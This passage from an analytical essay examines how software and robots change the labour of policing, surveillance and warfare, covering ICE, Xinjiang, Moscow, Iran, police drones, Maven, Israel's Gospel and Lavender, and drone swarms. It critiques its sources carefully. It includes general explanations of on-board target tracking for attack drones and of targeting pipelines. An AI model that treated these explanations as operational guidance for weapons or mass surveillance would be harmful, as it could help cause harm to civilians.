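ICE added more than 12,000 employees in a hiring surge while adopting these tools, and ELITE appeared on deportation officers' phones during the Minneapolis operation that winter. In *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, Loftus (2026) quotes a new officer who described ELITE as among the first apps that recruits receive "so they can start working", in some cases before their background checks were complete. The software seems to replace experience more than it replaces people, since a recruit with no informants and no knowledge of the area can still get a list of addresses on the first day.

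Arrests remained labour-intensive. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) cites the city of Minneapolis's estimate that the operation led to 4,000 arrests. About 3,000 federal agents were in the city at the peak, so that is little more than one arrest per agent over the whole campaign. This is only a rough measure, because agents came and went and some probably worked on transport or crowd control, but it suggests that a shortage of leads was no longer the main limit on arrests.

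### Xinjiang's task list

China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform covers Xinjiang, the western region where most Uyghurs live. Like ELITE, it flags people, but it also assigns the follow-up work. In 2019, Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the code of the police app that connects to the platform. The platform gathers records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and flags behaviour that the authorities consider abnormal, such as using too much electricity or carrying a phone registered to someone else. It then sends an officer a task, such as visiting a person and recording the answers to set questions. The app also scores officers on how well they complete their tasks.

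Checkpoints supply much of the data on movement. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes how checkpoint cameras match Uyghurs' faces to photographs police took at mandatory "health checks" and record when someone reaches the edge of their neighbourhood.

According to a leaked government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two-thirds, without a criminal charge to internment camps, which the government called education and training. They placed another 706 in criminal detention.

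Local officers no longer had to decide who looked suspicious, but the platform created a lot of other work. Xinjiang advertised about 100,000 security jobs in the year to mid-2017, and the Communist Party sent more than a million officials to visit or stay with local families. Together, the recruits and officials questioned residents, staffed checkpoints and entered much of the data. Most outside evidence about the platform dates from before 2020, so it is unclear how much of this is still true.

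### Protesters and conscripts in Moscow

Moscow has more than 200,000 cameras, and face recognition software in the metro compares passengers' faces with police lists. After a match, officers already posted at the station stop the passenger, so police don't have to wait outside the person's home.

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of the journey online and arrested Glukhin in the metro a week later. A court fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that police had used face recognition and ruled that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression, but by then Russia had stopped carrying out the court's judgments.

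Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases that year and found that face recognition had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters. Police also used it to detain people on their way to a protest, or on days when they expected one, which takes fewer officers than dispersing a crowd.

Also in 2023, Moscow's chief conscription officer said that the city would use its cameras to find men avoiding the draft. Under a law passed that April, a summons takes effect once it is in an electronic register, even if the man has not seen it, and he is automatically barred from leaving the country. If he fails to report within 20 days of the date on the summons, he also loses the right to drive, register property or take out a loan. The authorities can impose these penalties without finding him, but they still need officers to bring him into the army.

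### Iran's text messages

In April 2023 Iranian police began using cameras to detect women without headscarves in cars and texting warnings to the cars' registered owners. Two months later a police spokesman said the force had sent almost a million warnings, issued 133,174 orders to keep a car off the road for a set period, seized about 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts.

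A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that police and approved members of the public could use an app called Nazer to report a vehicle's plate, along with the location and time, and the owner would receive a warning. The mission also found that the authorities had flown drones to look for unveiled women and installed face recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university.

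The system punishes the owner of the car, who may not have been in it. It also depends on people taking the warnings seriously. Cameras made breaches easy to detect, but a widely rejected rule was still hard to enforce. Police seized about one car for every 500 warnings in those first two months, and seizing many more would have required officers, tow trucks and somewhere to put the cars. By 2025 many women in Tehran were going out without headscarves anyway, and the government had shelved a harsher dress law.

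### Drones that answer emergency calls

Police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018, and many American departments have copied them. When a suitable call comes in, an operator at headquarters launches a drone from a rooftop. It often arrives within a few minutes, before any patrol car, and officers can watch its video on their phones. If the operator sees that a fight has ended or that a reported gun is a cigarette lighter, the department may not need to send anyone.

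Chula Vista's own tallies suggest that roughly a quarter of drone flights close a call without sending a patrol officer. This saves officers time, but less than it may seem, because operators choose which calls get a drone and some of the calls they close would have taken an officer only a few minutes. A call can also be closed because the drone found nobody there, without any crime being solved. An officer still has to go if someone needs first aid or has to be arrested.

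Most published figures on these programmes come from police departments and drone manufacturers. In an outside analysis of nearly 10,000 Chula Vista flights, WIRED found in 2024 that drones were overhead more often in poorer neighbourhoods and that about one flight in ten had no recorded purpose. WIRED did not measure how many officer hours the drones saved. A department could measure this by sending drones to a random half of eligible calls.

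### Robots on the ground

Police use ground robots less than drones. Tokson lists robot dogs in New York, Los Angeles and several other places, where they are used mostly to look into dangerous spaces. Tokson also lists a 400-pound, cone-shaped patrol robot with a 360-degree camera and 16 microphones. New York tried it in a subway station in 2023, accompanied by officers, and withdrew it within months. In China, some patrol robots use face recognition to look for wanted people, then follow them until police arrive. Others can knock a suspect over or fire a net.

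The clearest benefit of police robots is that they can take an officer's place in front of a gun. In 2016, Los Angeles County deputies used a robot to take a rifle from a suspect lying in the desert. In 2024, a man barricaded in a Massachusetts house shot a state police robot dog three times. A full team still surrounded the suspect in both cases, so neither robot reduced the number of officers at the scene.

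Police very rarely use robots as weapons. In July 2016, Dallas police steered a bomb-disposal robot close to a gunman who had shot dead five officers, and killed him by detonating about a pound of explosive it carried. It was the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. People controlled the robot throughout and decided to detonate the explosive. In 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed itself a week later after protests.

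Tokson argues that a robot should never use deadly force to protect itself. The law lets police officers shoot in self-defence because their lives are at risk. A robot has no life to lose, so it can wait or let a suspect damage it.

### What happens when nobody overlooks anything

Police officers ignore many of the minor offences they see. An officer who lets a driver off with a warning softens a law that would be harsh if everyone paid the full penalty every time, and legislators may count on this when they set the penalty. At $50 a ticket, someone who speeds past the same school on 200 days a year pays $100 if caught twice and $10,000 if caught every time.

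A legislature can solve that problem by lowering the fine. New York's camera tickets already cost less than most tickets officers write for the same speed, and they add no points to the driver's licence. A lower fine does not help when people object to the rule itself, as with Iran's dress code. An officer's choice not to enforce such a rule may be the only protection people have.

Tokson points out that pervasive surveillance could give American police grounds to arrest almost anyone, if only for speeding or jaywalking. Even if police detected every offense, they could not arrest everyone, so someone would still have to choose whom to arrest. The choice would move from the officer on the street to whoever sets the software's priorities. That person would never meet the people affected and could select them for their politics.

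The main objection to this defence of discretion is that officers show mercy unevenly. Florida highway patrol officers often record a speeding driver as going just below the point at which the fine jumps. The economists Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello found in 2021 that white drivers got this favour more often than black and Hispanic drivers. Research on Chicago published in 2024 found that camera tickets roughly matched the racial mix of drivers on the road, while black drivers made up a far larger share of police stops than of traffic.

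Cameras can still produce unequal results. ProPublica found in 2022 that households in Chicago's mostly black and Hispanic postcodes had received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in mostly white areas. Wide, fast roads in the mostly black and Hispanic neighbourhoods probably explain part of the gap. Cameras treat drivers at the same speed alike, but officials decide where to put them, and a flat fine hurts poor households more.

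The other objection is that an officer's discretion does not help the victims of crimes that nobody wants the police to overlook. American police solve only about one burglary in seven, partly because detectives have too little time to investigate them. Better leads could help these victims if departments also had enough detectives to pursue those leads and enough prosecutors to take the cases.

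## Software that finds and ranks military targets

Palantir, which built ICE's map of deportation targets, also builds the US military's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System. Both are decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons, because a person formally makes the decision. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, examined four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and concluded that none was an autonomous weapon, because a person decided separately whether to attack.

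The distinction depends only on who takes the last step. Suppose software finds 500 vehicles in satellite images, discards 480 and ranks the other 20. An officer who approves strikes on the top five has made five decisions without ever seeing the 480 vehicles that the software discarded.

### Maven step by step

The American military started Project Maven because it had far more images than its analysts could review. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a 2022 statement by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that military analysts spent 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it.

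Maven collects the data automatically and shows it on one map. In 2024, it drew on 179 sources at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted communications. People in the industry told CSIS that the number of sources has risen significantly since.

Computer vision models search the pictures for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each one. The label for each object is a guess, which an analyst confirms or rejects. Staff still have to decide whether the object is a lawful target and worth a strike. The labels can become less accurate when conditions such as the weather change. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study, found that soldiers had switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling.

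When a user selects a target, Maven ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it. Pentagon demonstrations show it comparing their time to strike, distance and fuel needs. The quickest option may not be the safest for people nearby, so the factors used in the ranking matter.

The user sends the request up the chain of command. Once a commander approves it, the user can order the strike from the same screen. Drones and satellites then observe the result, and analysts can record the damage in Maven. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system can process those damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

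Much of the time saved comes from ordinary software. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said staff used to do this work in eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand. A shared map would have saved many of those hours even if people had made every detection themselves. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* calls it a mistake to describe Maven as an "AI targeting system", since only some of its parts are AI.

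### What language models add

In late 2024, Maven gained a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since moved to replace after a contract dispute. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, said a language model can answer officers' questions, find patterns over time in thousands of separate detections, help analysts interpret what an enemy intends, and suggest what to do next.

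An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which used to run part of Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats both figures but cites no test that supports either one.

Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to list targets of a given type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Forecast International, relying on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, says that Claude coordinated Maven's other parts and did not recommend targets directly. On that account, Maven could run without Claude, though operators would do more steps by hand. Both accounts could be true, because a model that only sorts a list compiled by other software still affects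 which targets the commander reads first.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The figure that CSIS calls the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In these exercises, soldiers practise finding a target, identifying it, checking that it is lawful, assigning it to a unit and firing. They start with simulations and work up to firing live rounds at practice targets.

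Probasco reported in August 2024 that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent strikes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell, which many people regard as the most efficient in American military history, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

Probasco does not define "performance" or give targets per hour or an error rate, saying that details of a system in use are not appropriate to publish. The research team interviewed people who had built and used Maven and watched a development exercise in June 2023. The team worked under an agreement with the 18th Airborne Corps, which supplied data from the system and had an interest in a good result. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

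The two staff numbers may not cover the same jobs. The 20 were the people in the cell, while the two thousand seem to include people elsewhere who supported the 2003 cell. The 20 do not include the company engineers who worked alongside the soldiers and taught them to use the system, the programmers at the 21 or more firms that helped build it, or the crews who operated the sensors and weapons. The exercises were also easier than a war, because practice targets do not hide among civilians or shoot back.

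The reduction in staff is probably still large. If a like-for-like count for 2003 were only 200 people, a cell of 20 would be a tenth of the size. But this comparison only measures efficiency. In the failed strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003, the military's inability to locate its targets precisely enough was a worse problem than slowness. Army leaders now hope to make 1,000 decisions an hour to strike or dismiss a target. At that rate, a cell of 20 could spend just over a minute of one person's time on each decision.

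### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones.

That is about 340 targets a day. Without the first day, the average is about 325, a third of the opening rate. Software that could handle 1,000 targets in February could presumably do the same in March, so something else must have limited the pace, perhaps the supply of aircraft and bombs, or of targets worth hitting. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports Stanley saying that the war had shown the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock.

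The first day's results were not due to Maven alone either. Forecast International points out that people normally do much of the work in advance, including building a database of thousands of possible targets. Maven speeds up some of that work.

Most of the fixed sites hit on the first day were probably already in such a database, including, by mistake, a girls' school in Minab that old records still showed as part of a military base. The software probably contributed more to finding targets that move, such as missile launchers, because nobody can list their positions months ahead. Outsiders can't calculate its share of the total without knowing how many targets Maven found, how many it only displayed, and how many people worked on them.

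### Maven's growth

Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. A Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Between those dates, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a "program of record", which brings stable funding. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported at the time that every regional command already used it. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for managing battles.

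The Marine Corps is giving more of its staff access to Maven under a larger licence that took effect on October 1, according to Vincent (2026), *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. The Coast Guard also wants Maven, according to Harper (2026), *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*.

Defense One reports that the Pentagon is extending Maven to logistics, supply chains, budgets and military readiness. Many of the new users therefore probably have nothing to do with choosing targets, and the number of accounts is a poor measure of how many people work on strikes. Maven's effect on commanders is clearer. They used to wait hours for new satellite images and now get them in minutes, with possible targets already marked.

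Outsiders may find it harder to follow what happens next. The Pentagon office responsible for Maven has been rebranded on President Trump's orders, and its website has been redesigned. Experts quoted in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) urged the office to share as much with the public as it used to.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel was using AI in air campaigns several years before the Iran war. It first used Fire Factory, which speeds up the planning of air strikes, in combat in 2021, according to IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute. Two other Israeli systems have drawn much more attention: the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which deals with buildings and other structures, and Lavender, which deals with people.

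The Gospel combines surveillance data from many sources and recommends places to attack. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a 2023 investigation based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, reports that the Gospel's recommendations included the homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that the military had sometimes created 50 targets a year in Gaza, while in 2021 the new system generated 100 a day.

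The system relied on hundreds of officers and soldiers in the military's new targeting division. One told +972 that they worked from a checklist, had no time to examine a target in depth, and felt judged by how many targets they produced. RUSI, a British defence think tank, was more sceptical about the software's role. It thought the system probably found patterns in the data while people created the targets, and that cross-checking by several analysts would use up some of the time saved.

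Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers give the program data on people the military already suspects of being militants and on a much larger population whose status is unknown. The program learns which traits are typical of the suspects, then looks for those traits in everyone else.

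A 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of such characteristics, including belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses, though civilians fleeing a war also change both.

Officers choose the score above which the military can treat someone as a target, and this choice involves the same trade-off as in face matching. The reporter Yuval Abraham says in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that Lavender rated all of Gaza's more than two million people, and he calls the threshold arbitrary.

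Six Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn's summary of Abraham's original investigation. They also said that the military knew the system was only 90% accurate, according to Fortune (2024), which could not verify their claims. If 90% accuracy means that nine in ten people on the list were militants, about 3,700 were not. The officers reportedly did little checking beyond confirming that the target was a man, and Longreads (2024) quotes one who called the human role a "rubber stamp".

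In these accounts, people made some of the most lethal choices. They decided to strike homes and how many civilian deaths to accept, and software made it practical to apply those decisions to thousands of names. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Another tool, called "Where's Daddy?", used phone locations to alert operators when a marked person had entered a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that Israel has a tool that does this.

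### What the Israeli military says

Israel's military, the IDF (2024), calls it "completely false" that these systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike in breach of international law. In its account, updated in October 2026, the Gospel suggests structures for an analyst to research. The analyst must check the suggestion independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander then decides whether to strike, after a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians. The IDF describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target.

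Much of this is compatible with what the officers described. They were talking about what happened under pressure in the first months of the war, while the IDF is mostly describing its rules, which soldiers do not always follow. But the accounts conflict on one point. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) includes a statement that the IDF does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Human Rights Watch found that the head of AI at the IDF's Unit 8200 gave a presentation in February 2023 on a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which was first used in Gaza in 2021.

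The officers are anonymous, and the IDF has not opened its systems to outsiders. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that nobody can fully test the claims without that access, but it concludes from the available evidence that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The Jerusalem Post, citing The Washington Post, describes a debate among senior IDF officers about the quality of AI-gathered intelligence and whether anyone was scrutinising the recommendations enough.

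### Do more targets mean more strikes?

Commanders want speed partly because many targets move. A missile crew can fire and drive away before a slow headquarters approves a strike, then fire again. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools sift through vast amounts of data in seconds, so leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". In Iran, according to Klare, officers valued being able to keep hitting enemy forces before they could recover.

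The software can also reveal threats that people would have missed. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded some footage that nobody watched. The software may also lead to better-informed strikes, because a commander can see friendly troops and civilians on the same map as the target. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the Israeli military's claim that the Gospel had reduced civilian casualties.

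Israel tracked more than a million phones to estimate how many residents had left each of 620 blocks in Gaza, and officers used the resulting map to decide what they could attack and with which weapons. Human Rights Watch points out that phone-mast data gives only rough locations, and that Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza. An occupied block could therefore look empty if its residents' phones had died.

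Critics argue that these systems lengthen the list of targets more than they improve it. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, quotes the scholars Renic and Schwarz, who see expansion as the purpose. A longer list can lead to more bombing if a shortage of targets was what used to stop it. Intelligence sources told +972 that in 2014 and 2021, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the Israeli air force ran out of targets of military value within three weeks and ten days respectively. Strike counts from +972, OPB and Klare allow a rough comparison:

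| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| Gaza, 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| Gaza, 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| Gaza, 2021 (the Gospel's first use) | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| Gaza, first five days of the 2023 war | 2,687 | 5 | 537 |
| Gaza, 2023 war to mid-December | more than 22,000 | 69 | about 320 |
| Iran, 2026 (American strikes) | more than 13,000 | 38 | about 340 |

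Israel struck fewer targets a day in 2021, when it first had the Gospel, than in 2012, though militaries may count targets differently, so small differences mean little. The rate rose sharply only in 2023, after the Hamas attack of October 7, when Israel also changed what it was willing to bomb. Half of the targets in the first five days were what the army calls "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. +972's sources said that striking them was meant to pressure Hamas through the civilian population.

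The software made more strikes possible, but Israel's leaders chose to carry them out. They could have used the longer list to pick the targets that endangered the fewest civilians. According to +972's sources, they instead extended the bombing to junior militants' homes, which would have been very hard on that scale if analysts had needed to find each name by hand.

The table also suggests that CSIS overstates Maven's effect. CSIS says the 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran were ten times what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 a day. Israel, with a much smaller air force, averaged nearly twice that in 2012. The claim makes more sense if it refers to how many targets a staff could process in a day, but CSIS does not say so.

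More strikes can also cancel out an improvement in accuracy. If a military hits the wrong target in one strike out of ten, it makes ten mistakes in 100 strikes. If software halves that error rate but the military carries out 300 strikes, the military makes 15 mistakes.

There is little evidence that accuracy has improved, although supporters of Maven have said that it makes strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm had increased after the technology was introduced, with no sign that the technology had reduced it. The extra deaths may have had little to do with software, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and the number of strikes rose. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*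 (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven made strikes more accurate in the first places where the United States tried it.

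## Military robots and how many one person can run

Targeting software can give a commander more targets than the available crews can strike. Robots relieve that shortage of crews only if each machine takes less than one crew's time, and most military robots still have at least one operator each.

Armed forces run robots in three ways. Most often, each machine has its own crew. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising teams of machines, cites a 2019 statement by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that military drones needed at least one operator per aircraft. American civil rules similarly bar anyone from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. Under one-to-many control, an operator supervises several robots at once, gives them tasks and steps in when one has a problem. In the third way, machines finish an attack alone after a person has picked the target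 or, more rarely, just the area to search.

### Finishing an attack without a signal

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers while watching their video through goggles. They often lose the radio link near the target, because the enemy puts jammers there and because trees and hills block the signal as the drone descends.

On-board tracking guides the drone over this last stretch. The pilot marks the target on the screen, and a chip on the drone stores what that patch of the picture looks like. In every new frame, the software finds the closest match, measures how far it is from the aiming point and steers to close the gap. The camera, chip and motors are all on the drone, so tracking continues if the radio link fails. But smoke can hide the target, or the tracker can switch to a similar vehicle nearby, and without a link the pilot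 cannot call off the attack.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that this kind of guidance had raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The figures seem to come from people who build and use the drones rather than from a controlled test. If they are roughly right, a crew can now hit about five times as many targets in the same number of flights, although it still flies one drone at a time.

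Both armies also have drones that trail a thin optical fibre, so radio jammers cannot block their signal. These drones don't save any labour, since a pilot has to steer for the whole flight.

A drone that tracks a target its pilot has marked is not an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, because the pilot selected the target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, meets the definition. It circles over an area and dives at an enemy radar when it detects one transmitting, without anyone approving that particular radar. Radars are unusually easy for a machine to recognise because they broadcast a distinctive signal, whereas a truck full of soldiers can look the same from above as one full of villagers.

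### How a swarm divides its work

A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate with each other, so an operator can instruct the whole group at once. DARPA's OFFSET programme, which ended in 2021, explored how to use up to 250 air and ground robots in a city.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes software that one OFFSET team built. To search a few streets, the operator requests an "overhead scan" by drawing a shape on a map, and can set the altitude and the number of drones. The software splits the area into smaller regions and creates a separate flight task for each. The robots bid for the tasks, and the software assigns each task to the winning bidder. In auctions like this, a robot usually bids according to how far it would have to travel and whether it has the right sensors. Each robot finds its own way around obstacles.

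Another OFFSET team used a central dispatcher. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how the dispatcher picks suitable robots near the place where the commander wants something done. When a drone's battery runs low, another can take over its task automatically. In an Oregon State University account, Julie Adams, who studied the system's commanders, compared their job to that of an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

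### The fan-out formula

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can effectively operate "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculated it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working properly again. The formula is:

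robots per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

A robot that runs for nine minutes alone and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of ten. The operator spends a minute on each robot in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs help again. A robot that someone steers constantly has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about one.

One operator can supervise 100 robots separately, at a minute each, only if each robot can work alone for 99 minutes, which is longer than most small drones can fly. Swarm software avoids this problem by letting the operator give one instruction to many robots. Directing 100 robots as five groups of 20 is closer to supervising five robots, provided each group handles its own minor problems.

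A higher fan-out does not always get more done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can increase a robot's neglect time just by making it drive more slowly, since it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Sending ten robots after two targets is also pointless, and in a crowded space robots get in each other's way.

### Why the real number is lower

In the example above, an operator with ten robots is busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within that limit would reduce the number of robots from ten to seven.

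Robots also have to wait for help. Cummings and Mitchell studied people supervising four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. A drone might wait in a queue while the operator dealt with another one, or because the operator had not noticed that it had a problem. They added this waiting time to the formula:

robots per operator = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

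With two minutes of waiting, the number of robots one person can run in the example drops from ten to four. In the simulation, including waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and the biggest cause was operators losing track of the situation. More automation shortened the queues but did not solve that problem. Even when the system acted by itself unless the operator objected, including waits cut the prediction by 36%.

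Operators can also misjudge their robots. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. If a robot can work alone for nine minutes but an operator who doesn't trust it checks it every five, the fan-out falls from ten to six. An operator who trusts it too much will leave it stuck. Perkins and colleagues tested the two most common fan-out models against people's actual performance, and both gave numbers that were too high.

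Jamming shortens the neglect time in the formula, because a robot that has lost satellite positioning drifts off course sooner. It also lengthens the interaction time, because instructions take longer to get through a poor connection. If jamming cuts neglect time from nine minutes to three and doubles interaction time to two, fan-out drops from ten to 2.5. If the link fails completely, the operator cannot help at all. DARPA's CODE programme tried to solve this problem by having aircraft cooperate on a plan they already had. *GURU* describes trials in which one commander supervised several aircraft, some of them without communications or satellite positioning. The aircraft could carry on during an outage, but the commander could not supervise them until the link returned.

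The formula also works best when robots need help at different times. In a war they often need it at the same moment, because a jammer or an ambush affects all of them. If ten robots each need a minute of the operator's attention at the same time, the last one waits nine minutes.

The number of robots one person controls can change when some are lost or when that person takes over a colleague's. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 volunteers seven-second clips of simulated swarms in which one drone vanished, and asked what colour it had been. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight or more, accuracy fell, and some volunteers said they felt stressed or panicked. The volunteers were ordinary people recruited online, and real software could flag a missing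 drone, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that someone who manages eight robots well can suddenly manage sixteen.

### What operators have managed in tests

In good conditions, one person seems able to run between five and ten drones that need individual attention. In *FleetScape* (2026), expert pilots inspected a simulated building for seven minutes using a mixed-reality model of the site, with no jamming or enemy fire. The calculated fan-out, or number of drones one person can run, was 10.6. *FleetScape* treats this as an upper limit for reliable drones and describes five to ten as more realistic.

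The highest number comes from OFFSET's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Two trained commanders took turns using a virtual-reality headset to direct a swarm of about 100 air and ground robots in a mock town. Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload from measurements of their bodies and speech, combined with a model of how much they had to look at. Only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates counted as overload, and the commanders completed their missions.

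The result is impressive, but the exercise was much simpler than a battle. Printed tags represented civilians, enemies and bombs, so a robot could identify them by reading a code. A robot hit by an "enemy" could drive to a "medic" and start again. Radio links did drop out at times, when robots lost their line of sight to the base station. The count of one commander also leaves out the people who positioned the robots and switched them on.

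Combat swarms have been much smaller. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones and never with more than eight. A three-drone swarm needed a crew of three, or one person per drone, for a job that would otherwise have taken nine people.

### Ukraine's ground robots

Ukraine's ground robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, or about 1,000 a day (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Most of the robots are small wheeled or tracked vehicles that a soldier drives remotely, often over the satellite internet service Starlink. They became essential because Russian FPV drones have made the area near the front too dangerous for trucks and ambulances.

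The vast majority of missions are supply runs. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New Battlefield Robot Drove, Swam and Hauled Ammo for 40 Km* describes an amphibious robot that carried supplies and ammunition over 40 kilometres of land and water on its first frontline mission. Robots also bring back wounded soldiers, scout, lay and clear mines, launch drones and attack Russian positions. But *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026), from Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, describes all 31,398 October missions as supply or evacuation. That total probably excludes combat missions, so its growth does not measure how often robots fight.

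The figures come from Delta, Ukraine's battle-management system. It is a shared online map of friendly and enemy positions, built from drone video, satellite images, sensors and soldiers' reports. Units stream video into it, and commanders use it to pass on targets and see which crews are flying where. Like Maven, it puts several steps of the chain of force on one screen, while people decide whether to attack.

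Units also earn "e-points" for each successful robot mission they log in Delta, which they can spend on equipment in an online shop, the Brave1 Marketplace. This rewards units for using robots, but also for recording missions that they might not have reported before. Some of the fourfold rise may therefore reflect better record-keeping, though probably not most of it, since Ukraine was also buying many more robots.

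The same system records attacks by flying drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026) reports that drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January 1 and October 25. Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, checks a video of each hit. This is better evidence than armies usually offer for enemy losses, but a video of an explosion may not show whether a soldier was hurt, and the ministry has an interest in reporting a high total.

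### Did robots replace infantry or fill a shortage?

Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that in some sectors, at most 12 Ukrainian fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. That is about one person for every 400 to 800 metres. Drones, ground robots, sensors, mines and artillery cover the gaps.

Livingstone writes that Ukraine is replacing infantry in many cases, but the article also gives plenty of evidence that Ukraine is short of soldiers. Frontline units often have only 50% to 60% of the soldiers they should, and some have 30%. About 200,000 soldiers are absent without leave, around 2 million men are avoiding mobilisation, and analysts put the overall shortfall at 300,000. If Ukraine had those soldiers, it would probably put more than 12 in such a sector.

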